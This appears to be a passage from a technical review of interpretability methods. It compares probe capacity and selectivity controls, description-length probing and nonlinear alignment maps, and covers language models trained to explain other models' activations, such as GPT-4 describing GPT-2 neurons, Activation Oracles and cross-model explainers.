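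The paper does not vary the trained explainer's size, but it reports a failure that extra filters would not have fixed. An early version of the explainer was a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in the signal. It could not represent that the same shape matters more in one place than in another, and it learned only to output an average explanation. Adding an input that encodes position solved the problem.

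In *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025) use no separate explainer. They train one vision transformer, on ImageNet only, to output both a class and a score for each of 49 patches, with Shapley values estimated by Kernel SHAP as the targets for the scores. To explain a classifier for another dataset, they subtract the weights of an ImageNet model trained without explanations from those of one trained with them, and add 0.7 times the difference to the classifier's weights.

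The modified classifiers averaged 88.6 percent accuracy across ten datasets, compared with 89.0 percent before the change. The table shows how well their explanations matched Kernel SHAP's estimates for the original classifiers.

| Model | Same top patch | Overlap of top ten patches | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier without explanation training | 0.009 | 0.076 | −0.145 |
| Classifier with the added difference | 0.133 | 0.279 | 0.200 |
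| Trained on explanations for the same dataset | 0.248 | 0.328 | 0.242 |

The model trained on each dataset's own explanations was also the most accurate classifier, at 90.9 percent. Training one network to both predict and explain therefore does not always reduce accuracy, although it did in *Gnothi Seauton*.

After the ability to explain was transferred to them, the modified classifiers agreed with Kernel SHAP on the most important patch about half as often as the models trained for each dataset, but the gap was much smaller for the top ten patches. Kernel SHAP is itself noisy, since a second run with the same settings had an overlap of only 0.211 with the first. Both kinds of trained model did better than that, probably because training averages out some of the noise.

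Yoshikawa and colleagues also tested which layers had to change. Changing only the last six of the twelve blocks gave 84 percent of the improvement in rank correlation, while changing only the first six gave almost none. The early layers of a classifier may therefore already supply what an explainer needs, which fits the success of side networks that read a frozen model.

In another control, the researchers shuffled the explanations among the ImageNet photographs before training, so that each photograph was paired with the explanation of a different one. The resulting difference in weights still gave 96 percent of the improvement in rank correlation, but only 57 percent of the improvement in finding the top patch. Most of the gain in rank correlation therefore required no correct information about which patches mattered in a particular photograph, so a trained explainer can easily appear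 better than it is on this measure.

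## How powerful a probe of hidden activations should be

The side networks of *Gnothi Seauton* could be small because they read activations that a large classifier had already computed. A probe reads activations too, but researchers use it to find out what the target model has computed. They run the frozen target on labelled examples, record its activations at one layer, and train the probe to predict the labels from them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a linear probe that Bürger and colleagues trained in 2024 to tell true statements from false ones, using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. After some preprocessing, the probe judged 94 percent of the test statements correctly.

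If the property is a number, such as an object's position, training a linear probe is ordinary regression. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the formula

$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \lVert Y - AW\rVert^2$$

where each row of $A$ holds the activations for one example and $Y$ holds the values to predict. A nonlinear probe replaces $AW$ with the output of a small multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network with at least one hidden layer.

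A probe's success is ambiguous. The target may have computed the property, or the probe may have computed it from other information in the activations. Suppose a layer stores two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 1 or −1, and the property is their product. A linear probe does no better than chance, as we saw with linear surrogates. An MLP with two hidden units predicts the product perfectly, because

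$$x_1x_2 = |x_1+x_2| - 1$$

and two units are enough to compute an absolute value. But the target may never have multiplied the numbers. According to *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, a large gap between linear and nonlinear probes would indicate that the model represents the property nonlinearly. In this example there is a large gap even though the target only stores the two ingredients.

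### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags such as singular noun or adjective. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. If "dog" drew the tag for adverbs, the probe had to label every "dog" an adverb. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is

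$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Their other task was to find each word's head, the word it depends on grammatically. In "she reads books", the head of "books" is "reads". The control task randomly gave each vocabulary word one of three rules: choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last. The simplest probe for this task was bilinear, meaning it scored pairs of words with a single matrix of weights.

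| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real heads | Random heads | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| MLP, 1 hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |
| MLP, 2 hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 | 93.9% | 92.0% | 1.9 |

On parts of speech, the MLPs were 0.1 point more accurate than the linear probe but far better at memorising random tags. Their high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. On syntactic heads, the MLPs were 3 to 5 points more accurate than the bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang accept that the bilinear probe misses some information about sentence structure, and they suggest that an MLP with its settings tuned for selectivity may sometimes be the better choice.

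Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the usual way to limit a probe's capacity, but it did not reliably improve selectivity. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better. With 10 units, the one-layer MLP scored 97.2 percent on real tags and 80.6 percent on random ones, a selectivity of 16.6. A rank-10 linear probe, which also had to compress the activations into ten numbers, had a selectivity of 33.0.

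Those two probes have the same number of weights. ELMo gives 1,024 activations per word, so each probe has $1{,}024\times10 + 10\times45 = 10{,}690$ weights, leaving out constants. One passage in the paper gives the MLP's width as 45 instead of 10, which would mean 48,105 weights, close to the 46,080 of the unrestricted linear probe, whose selectivity was 26.0. With either width, the nonlinear probe memorised more than a linear probe with about the same number of parameters, so parameter count alone doesn't determine how much a probe can learn on its own.

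The extra capacity also changed which errors the probe made. The MLP often labelled singular names such as "Environmental Systems Co." as plural, apparently because of the final "s" in "Systems". The linear probe made this mistake much less often, but the MLP was considerably better at telling nouns from adjectives.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe scored 97.2 percent on ELMo's first contextual layer and 96.6 percent on its second, but selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 on the first. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer scores higher partly because the probe can identify the word more easily there, and many words nearly always have the same tag.

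### What random labels can't detect

Random labels test whether a probe can memorise, but not whether it can compute the property itself. The MLP with two hidden units in the product example could not memorise random tags for thousands of words, so it would have high selectivity, but it would still compute a product that the target had never computed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property, which is too strong for properties that take only a little computation.

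A high score on random labels also depends on the activations, which can make it easy or hard for the probe to identify a word and look up its tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the random-label test after applying it to a probe that prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier on its activations. The probe scored 74.48 percent on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper indicated that it was the most selective.

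### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues reject the idea that a probe should be weak. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020), they define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property $T$ and the activations $R$. If $q$ is the probe, the bound that L2X uses to train its selector becomes

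$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T\mid R)$$

where $H_q(T\mid R)$ is the probe's cross-entropy, the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability it gives to the correct label. The gap between the two sides is the average divergence between the probe's probabilities and the true ones, so the most accurate probe gives the tightest bound.

For English parts of speech, $H(T)$ was 3.61 bits, and the best probe of BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. The activations therefore carry at least about 3.38 bits about the tag. A weaker probe with a cross-entropy of 0.5 bits would establish only 3.11 bits, but that wouldn't mean the rest was missing. To get a tight bound, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 MLPs of various depths and widths for each estimate and kept the one that did best on validation data.

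On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the activations encode the property or the probe has learned the task, because a probe can learn the task only from activations that carry the information. Pimentel and colleagues also object to penalising memorisation, since knowing a language involves memorising many words.

Their argument has an awkward consequence for probing itself. The data-processing inequality states that processing data can't add information about anything. Activations are computed from the sentence $S$, so

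$$I(T;S) \;\ge\; I(T;\text{BERT}(S))$$

Now assume that no two sentences produce the same activations. This is plausible because there are only countably many sentences, while, ignoring rounding, activations are vectors of real numbers. One could then recover the sentence from its activations, so the inequality also holds in the other direction, and BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

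The same would be true of every layer of any network that keeps sentences distinct, including an untrained one. A perfect probe would give all of them the same score, so the score would measure a fact about language and nothing about the network. Pimentel and colleagues draw this conclusion and recommend studying how easily a probe can extract the information, but they don't define ease of extraction. They point out that counting a probe's layers wouldn't measure it, because an MLP with one hidden layer can represent any function on a bounded range of inputs if it is wide enough.

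Their experiments also show how far real probes are from perfect ones. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. One can in principle recover the word from BERT's activations, so they must contain at least as much information about the tag as the word does. Yet the estimates of this information were higher for BERT than for fastText in only five of eleven languages, by at most 9 percent of $H(T)$. For Turkish, the remaining uncertainty about the tag was 0.36 bit with BERT and 0.23 bit with fastText. BERT did better in all eleven languages at labelling the grammatical relation between two words, but by no more than about 12 percent. The probes evidently missed information that was present, partly because they had limited training data.

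Advocates of strong probes and advocates of weak ones are answering different questions. A strong probe estimates how much information the activations contain, whereas a weak one tests whether that information can be extracted with little further processing. People who want to know what the target model has computed need to answer the second question. The best evidence is a weak probe that succeeds on the activations but fails on the input, because the target must then have done the processing that made the information easy to extract.

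Even a weak probe needs a baseline for comparison. Hewitt and Liang also tried their linear probe on ELMo's word vectors after an untrained network had mixed in some context. The probe identified parts of speech with 96.3 percent accuracy, compared with 97.2 percent when it used ELMo's first layer, so training ELMo's contextual layers accounts for very little of the accuracy.

### Counting the probe's effort in bits

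In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how easily labels can be extracted from activations without choosing the probe's size in advance. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations for a set of examples, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a probe that predicts the labels well shortens the message. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the message must also include the bits needed to convey it.

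In the online version of the code, Alice never sends the probe. She sends a first block of $t_1$ labels without any help, and both of them train the same probe on those labels. She uses this probe to encode the next block, then they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With $K$ classes and blocks ending at $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the total is

$$L = t_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

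where $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and a probe of one layer guesses at random until it has 10 of them, then gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99. The message takes $10 + 990\times0.0145 \approx 24$ bits. If a probe of another layer needs 500 labels to get that good, its message takes about 507 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the property is much harder to extract from the second layer.

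The variational version sends the probe explicitly. It treats each weight as uncertain and charges fewer bits for weights that don't have to be precise:

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_i \log_2 p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. Voita and Titov used a form of this code that also removes units the probe doesn't need.

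They repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives the length of the online code in kilobits. Layer 0 holds the word vectors without context. The variational code gave similar results.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
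| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. Voita and Titov tried ten probe sizes at this layer. The probe was more accurate on random tags at eight of those sizes, but the real tags had a shorter code at all ten.

The extra bits went into a larger pruned probe. Both probes started with about 2.07 million weights. For real tags at layer 1, the probe kept about 40,000 of them, with 664 of its 1,024 inputs and hidden layers of 55 and 35 units. For random tags, it kept about 307,000 weights. The measurement therefore determines the probe's size, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a size and defend it.

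In another experiment, they replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. The next table compares parts of speech with constituent labels, which identify a group of words as, for instance, a noun phrase. It again gives online code lengths in kilobits.

| What the probe reads | Parts of speech: accuracy | Code | Constituents: accuracy | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors without context | 91.3% | 462 | 75.9% | 1,149 |
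| Layer 1, random weights | 95.7% | 294 | 77.6% | 1,081 |
| Layer 1, trained weights | 97.8% | 192 | 86.4% | 570 |

For parts of speech, random layers provide 62 percent of the total saving over word vectors. For constituents they provide only 12 percent, and the other 88 percent comes from what ELMo learned. Across the seven tasks that Voita and Titov tried, the trained model had the shorter code in every result but one. For coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the variational code at layer 2 was slightly shorter with random weights.

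Description length still depends on the kind of probe. In the product example, an MLP would have a short code whether the layer stored the product or only $x_1$ and $x_2$, because it needs few weights to multiply them. A short code therefore shows that little computation remains, but the target may not have finished it.

### Maps that fit any algorithm to any network

Even an ideal probe can't show whether the target model uses the property. To test this, researchers intervene on the activations and check whether the output changes as it would if the model used the property. Sutter and colleagues found that the dispute about how powerful a probe should be also applies to these experiments.

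A language model might complete "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to" with "Anna". One hypothesis is that it computes a variable recording which name appears again, and then outputs the other name. To find this variable, researchers train an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates. They reserve some of these coordinates for the variable, replace their values with those from a sentence in which Anna gives the book, and apply $\phi^{-1}$ to turn the coordinates back into activations. The rest of the model then runs as usual and, if the hypothesis is right, should output "Ben". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the model's output matches that of the hypothesised algorithm.

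Most researchers restrict $\phi$ to linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any restriction, some map fits any algorithm to any network perfectly. They make five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
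- The network has enough layers and units for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof uses combinations of coordinates that arise only through swapping. No ordinary input produces them, so the map can turn each one into activations from which the network gives the answer that the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and because networks are continuous, there are infinitely many close by, so the map can remain invertible. Without a swap, $\phi^{-1}$ undoes $\phi$, so the network must already solve the task.

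A map of this kind itself performs the algorithm's computation, much as a selector can classify an input and encode the answer in its choice of features. High interchange accuracy is therefore not evidence that the network uses the variable.

The theorem only proves that the map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Anna and Ben. With a nonlinear map, interchange accuracy was 100 percent for randomly initialised models of every size, even though these models can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it assumes a network that solves the task.

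Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through training. It began to solve the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and linear maps came close only for the fully trained model. The complexity of the map needed therefore reflects something about the model, as description length does for probes. But they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

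The perfect scores depended on familiar names, and interchange accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training sentences. The map had presumably learned to handle particular names, much as a probe can memorise a tag for each word. Testing on new names would have exposed the problem here, and Sutter and colleagues argue that such generalisation should be central to this kind of analysis. Testing generalisation isn't a complete answer, because their maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names.

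### Whether linear maps are a way out

The simplest reply is to keep the maps linear. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody has found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly, although researchers have found clearly nonlinear representations in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. This supports linear maps as a working assumption, but less than it seems to, because most researchers have searched with linear maps. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. Both claims can be true, because a network can encode a concept without using it.

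Linear maps can be misleading too. *Parasite Features* (2026) discusses the theorem and shows that even rotations, which are among the most restricted linear maps, can fit spurious features. In one of its examples, a map uses an added neuron that has no causal role in the model. Sutter and colleagues had also noticed that the interchange accuracy of their linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task.

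Another response is to require more than matching outputs. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm agree under every corresponding intervention, this may not show where the network represents each variable. Its definition of a constructive abstraction therefore assigns each variable a separate part of the network. This makes the claim more precise but can't settle the dispute alone, because the map in the theorem also gives each variable separate coordinates, and it does its computation before producing them.

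*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) accepts nonlinear probes and examines which kinds are justified. It warns that if a probe can approximate any function, its success may come from its own expressive power. A language model trained to read activations is an extreme case of such a probe. Two networks can perform the same computation with different internal coordinates, and the paper uses this fact to narrow the acceptable families of probe. Some nonlinearity seems hard to avoid, since an established probe for sentence structure uses squared distances.

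### Linear and nonlinear probes on current models

Recent comparisons on language models suggest that nonlinear probes often add little. *Activations as Features* (2025) trained probes to grade essays from the activations of Llama-2-7B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and tested them on essay topics they had not been trained on. The nonlinear probe had one hidden layer of 256 units. Each layer of these models has 4,096 activations, so the nonlinear probe had about a million weights, compared with about 4,000 for a linear probe of one score. The linear probe did better on all three models. The two were close on overall quality and content, but the nonlinear probe was markedly worse on the other traits, such as organisation.

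The MLP probably learned patterns that held only for the training topics. A lack of capacity can't explain the result, because an MLP of this width can represent any linear function. The result favours linear probes for predicting on new topics, but it doesn't rule out nonlinear information that a better-trained MLP could extract.

*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) probed language models and vision-language models for directions and angles. Nonlinear probes had higher accuracy than linear ones, but the conclusions were the same. With both kinds of probe, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored higher than LLaMA2-7B, and accuracy rose up to layer 20 and fell from layer 21 to layer 28. A linear probe may therefore be enough for comparing models or layers, even if it misses some of the information.

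It isn't obvious why linear probes work so well on deep nonlinear networks. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) proposes that the architecture forces models to keep some information in linear form. It also notes that researchers have changed models' behaviour by taking directions found with linear probes and adding them to the activations. Changing behaviour this way is better evidence that a model uses a property than a probe's accuracy is.

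Newer models still need controls, and the best control depends on the shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied hidden states from models' step-by-step reasoning into runs where the model had to answer directly, and trained probes to predict whether the answer would be correct. States from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often, so a probe could score well by recognising only a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserved the link between position and success but removed any other link between the states and success.

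The paper reports performance as AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Selectivity, defined as the probe's AUROC minus the control's, was positive for all 50 probes at the layers studied, averaging 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. These gaps are large enough that the probes were clearly detecting more than position.

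## Language models trained to explain language models

A probe can only predict labels that researchers chose before training it. A language model used as an explainer can describe an activation in a sentence, or answer a question that nobody wrote in advance. It has far more capacity than the strongest probes described above. It also has knowledge of the world, so it may give a good answer without using the activation.

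### GPT-4 and the neurons of GPT-2

In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to describe each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019. Each neuron is a single unit with one activation value for every token of a text.

The news site The Decoder lists three steps. GPT-4 first receives text together with a neuron's activations and writes a short description of the neuron. It then simulates the neuron by using the description to predict its activation at each token. The last step scores the description by comparing the simulated activations with the real ones.

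Suppose a neuron's activations on the six words "She flew to Paris on Monday" are 0, 0, 0, 9, 0 and 2. Given the description "city names", the simulator might predict 0, 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, which has a correlation of 0.98 with the real values. Given "days of the week", it might predict 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, and the correlation would be 0.02.

Just over 1,000 descriptions, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI found most of those neurons uninteresting. More capable explainers scored higher on average, although GPT-4's descriptions were still worse than those written by people. Since the target model stayed the same, the higher scores are fairly direct evidence that a stronger explainer helps. A low score is harder to interpret, because GPT-4 may have simulated the neuron badly from a good description, or the neuron may have no short description.

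GPT-4 received GPT-2's activations as numbers written next to words, as a human reader would, so its internal vectors didn't need to resemble GPT-2's.

A high correlation also doesn't show that the neuron affects the model's output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) therefore proposes two tests of such descriptions. The first checks whether the neuron activates on all the texts that refer to the described concept and on no others. The second uses interventions on the neuron to check whether the concept's effect on the output passes through it.

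### Inserting an activation as if it were a word

An explainer can also receive the activation itself. A language model converts each token into a vector, called its embedding. Each layer then adds to this vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. A vector from the target's residual stream has the same width as the target's embeddings, so an explainer that is a copy of the target can receive it in place of a token's embedding.

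In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, which trains a language model to answer questions about activations inserted into it. The training data include, for example, conversations in which a hidden instruction told the model being explained to talk like a pirate. The explainer receives activations from such a conversation, along with a question about the assistant's tone, and learns to give the known answer.

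Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained explainers on a wider mixture of tasks. The explainer's prompt states the layer, contains a question mark as a placeholder for each activation, and ends with a question such as whether the text is positive. After the explainer's second layer, the activation $v$ changes the placeholder's vector $h$ to

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

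The fraction keeps only the direction of $v$, and multiplying by $\lVert h\rVert$ makes the added vector as long as the placeholder's own vector. An activation of length 200 and one of length 5 are therefore both added at the same length.

The training mixture had about a million examples. It included questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, and a task of predicting the words just before or after the activations. The prediction task needs no labels, so any text can supply more examples.

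Karvonen and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's weights and adds to each weight matrix a correction made from two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has 131,072 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 GPU-hours, on a newer type of GPU, for a 70-billion-parameter model.

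Each oracle started as a copy of the model whose activations it would read. Copying is convenient here for the same reason as with image classifiers, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that the activation vectors then fit the oracle without conversion. But the explainer was always the same size as its target, so the results don't show what a smaller or larger explainer would do.

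### Three tasks with known answers

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares copies of the target model with other models as explainers. In each of three tasks, the explainer had to learn explanations produced by an existing interpretability method.

In feature description, the explainer describes which texts activate a given direction in the residual stream. The directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. One feature might respond to city names. The dictionary for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 features. The training descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public database. Language models wrote them after reading texts that activate each feature, much as GPT-4 did for neurons.

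In an example of activation patching, the target receives "Paris is the capital of" and a list of possible answers. The researchers replace the activation at one token, in a block of neighbouring layers, with the activation from the same place in "Rome is the capital of", and record whether the answer changes and to what. The explainer receives the Paris prompt, the location of the replacement and the inserted activation, and has to predict the result.

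In input ablation, the target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, such as "Hint: B". The explainer receives the question and the hint as text, but no activations, and predicts what the target would answer if the hint were removed.

For feature description, an explainer from another model family, or of another width, needs a translation. Li, Guo and colleagues multiply each feature $v$ from layer $\ell$ by a matrix $\Pi_\ell$, the projection, and train it together with the explainer to minimise

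$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{v,\ell}\big[\log p(E \mid \Pi_\ell v,\ \ell)\big]$$

where $E$ is the training description. Llama-3.1-8B has vectors of 4,096 numbers and Llama-3.1-70B has vectors of 8,192, so each projection between them has about 34 million weights. Qwen3-8B also gets a projection. Its vectors are as wide as those of Llama-3.1-8B, but the same position in the two vectors doesn't have the same meaning.

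### Who describes Llama-3.1-8B best

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B as the target. For held-out features, the first score is another language model's rating of how similar the explainer's description is to Neuronpedia's. All the other columns use the correlation between simulated and real activations. "Full activations" are complete residual-stream vectors from ordinary web text, and "differences" are one prompt's activations minus another's, such as for prompts about Paris and Rome. The explainers were trained only on features. All scores are multiplied by 100.

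| Explainer | Held-out features, rating | Held-out features, simulation | Full activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA only | 76.0 | 45.6 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, LoRA only, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
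| Llama-3.1-70B, LoRA only, pretrained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training, best of 5 | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

Neuronpedia's own descriptions have a simulation score of 43.3, slightly below that of the explainer trained on them. This resembles the earlier cases in which an explainer was more accurate than its noisy training targets. For example, one feature responds to phrases such as "rather than". Neuronpedia's description mentions computational processes, while the explainer correctly describes comparisons and contrasts. The researchers examined 100 descriptions with the lowest rating and judged only about 27 percent to be plain errors by the explainer.

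The copy also learned from fewer examples. The next table shows what percentage of its final score each method reached when trained on 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8 percent of the training data.

| Explainer | Held-out features, rating | Held-out features, simulation | Full activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71 | 80 | 89 | 81 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35 | 24 | 46 | 66 |
| Most similar training feature | 55 | 56 | 55 | 75 |

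Llama's final scores are also higher, so the absolute gaps are wider. Llama would score about 54 on the rating and Qwen about 25. Some of this gap probably comes from the need for translation, since Qwen has to learn a projection with 16.8 million weights for each layer before it can use its existing knowledge, while Llama can start describing at once.

### Similarity or size

A 70B model describes Llama-3.1-8B less well than a copy of Llama-3.1-8B does, despite being nearly nine times as large. The researchers explain this by proposing that the similarity between the two models' activations predicts how good the explainer will be. Two versions of the 70B explainer support this. They have the same size and training data, but for one of them the researchers first fitted the projection to map Llama-3.1-8B's activations close to the 70B model's activations on the same text. This raised the score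 on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8.

Llama-3-8B explains Llama-3.1-8B about as well as Llama-3.1-8B explains itself. The two are separate models, but they have the same architecture and nearly the same training, and their activations have a similarity of 97 percent. An explainer therefore doesn't have to be the target model, as long as it uses nearly the same internal coordinates.

The evidence that size matters little is much weaker. Only one explainer, the 70B model, was larger than the target, and the researchers tuned it only with LoRA. LoRA didn't hurt the 8B copy, but the copy could already use the target's vectors, while the 70B model had to learn to use another model's. The random projection was a bigger handicap than it seems, because LoRA training also restricted it to low-rank updates, which can correct only a few directions and so left most of the matrix random.

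Even the pretrained projection was rough, with an average similarity of 21 percent between the projected activations and the 70B model's own. The 70B model still matched the copy's simulation score on held-out features (45.2 against 45.1), but it did worse on full activations and differences, which neither model had trained on. A better projection might have closed that gap or put the larger model ahead.

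A copy of Gemma-2-9B explained the model less well than the version its developers had also trained to follow instructions. On held-out features, the copy's ratings averaged 43.5 and the instruction-tuned model's averaged 57.1. Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5. The instruction-tuned model's activations differ a little from the target's, but its greater skill at answering apparently mattered more.

Similarity and capability both seem to help, but the experiment doesn't measure the effect of either one while holding the other fixed. Li, Guo and colleagues leave the effect of the explainer's capacity to future work. A fair test would need explainers of several sizes, all fully tuned, with projections that translate the target's activations equally well.

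The access also explains why a stronger explainer did better with GPT-2's neurons, since GPT-4 didn't have to read vectors in another model's coordinates.

### Predicting interventions

Patching and input ablation allow a cleaner comparison, because each of two models explained both itself and the other. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were exactly right.

| Target | Explainer | Patching | Removing the hint |
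|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 56.7 |

Each model predicted its own results better than the other model predicted them. If one model were the stronger explainer overall, it would have predicted both models' results more accurately. Training was also essential, since untrained copies were exactly right in at most 9 percent of cases.

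But most of the copy's advantage does not come from the inserted activation. Qwen trained without the activation still predicted 59.9 percent of its own patching results, more than Llama predicted with it. Likewise, when Llama was the target, its copy scored 45.2 percent without the activation, while Qwen scored 41.7 percent with it. The activation added only about 4 points to each copy's score.

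In the hint task, the explainer receives no activations. To predict what the target would answer without the hint, the explainer can answer the question itself, and a copy of the target will tend to choose the same answer. By the recovery argument, predicting the answer from text alone takes nearly all of the target's computation, and a copy starts with the weights that perform it. This is a reason to prefer a copy, but the copy doesn't need to inspect its own internals to have this advantage.

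### Explainer size in 2026

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) tests explainers of several sizes on other models' activations. It translates the activations with an adapter, which is more elaborate than a single matrix and turns each activation into a series of vectors that the explainer reads as if they were words. The first stage of training teaches the adapter to produce vectors from which a frozen explainer can reconstruct the text that produced the activation. The second stage trains both the adapter and a LoRA correction to the explainer on answering questions about that text.

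With this preparation, an explainer built from a different model did nearly as well as a copy of the target. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, a Llama explainer scored 0.286 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers. Qwen3-4B, which is half the size and from a different family, scored 0.274. Larger explainers generally did better. A 4-billion-parameter explainer of a 12-billion-parameter model needed 14.3 GPU-hours for one pass through both stages, compared with 33.6 when the 12-billion-parameter model explained itself, and their validation losses differed by 0.059. Some of the saving came from storing the activations in advance, so that the target didn't occupy memory during training.

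In the same paper's experiments, extra capacity helped more in the explainer than in the adapter. The validation loss was 1.682 with a one-layer attention adapter of 163 million parameters and 1.686 with a four-layer adapter of 399 million. With a two-layer adapter, raising the explainer's LoRA correction from 33 million to 132 million parameters lowered the loss to 1.639. Repeated runs in a similar setting differed by about 0.001, so this improvement is real but modest.

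These results suggest that some of the copy's lead in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* came from a poor translation. However, the two papers use different tests. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* tests explanations of what the input text was about, while Li, Guo and colleagues test explanations of what activates a feature or what an intervention does.

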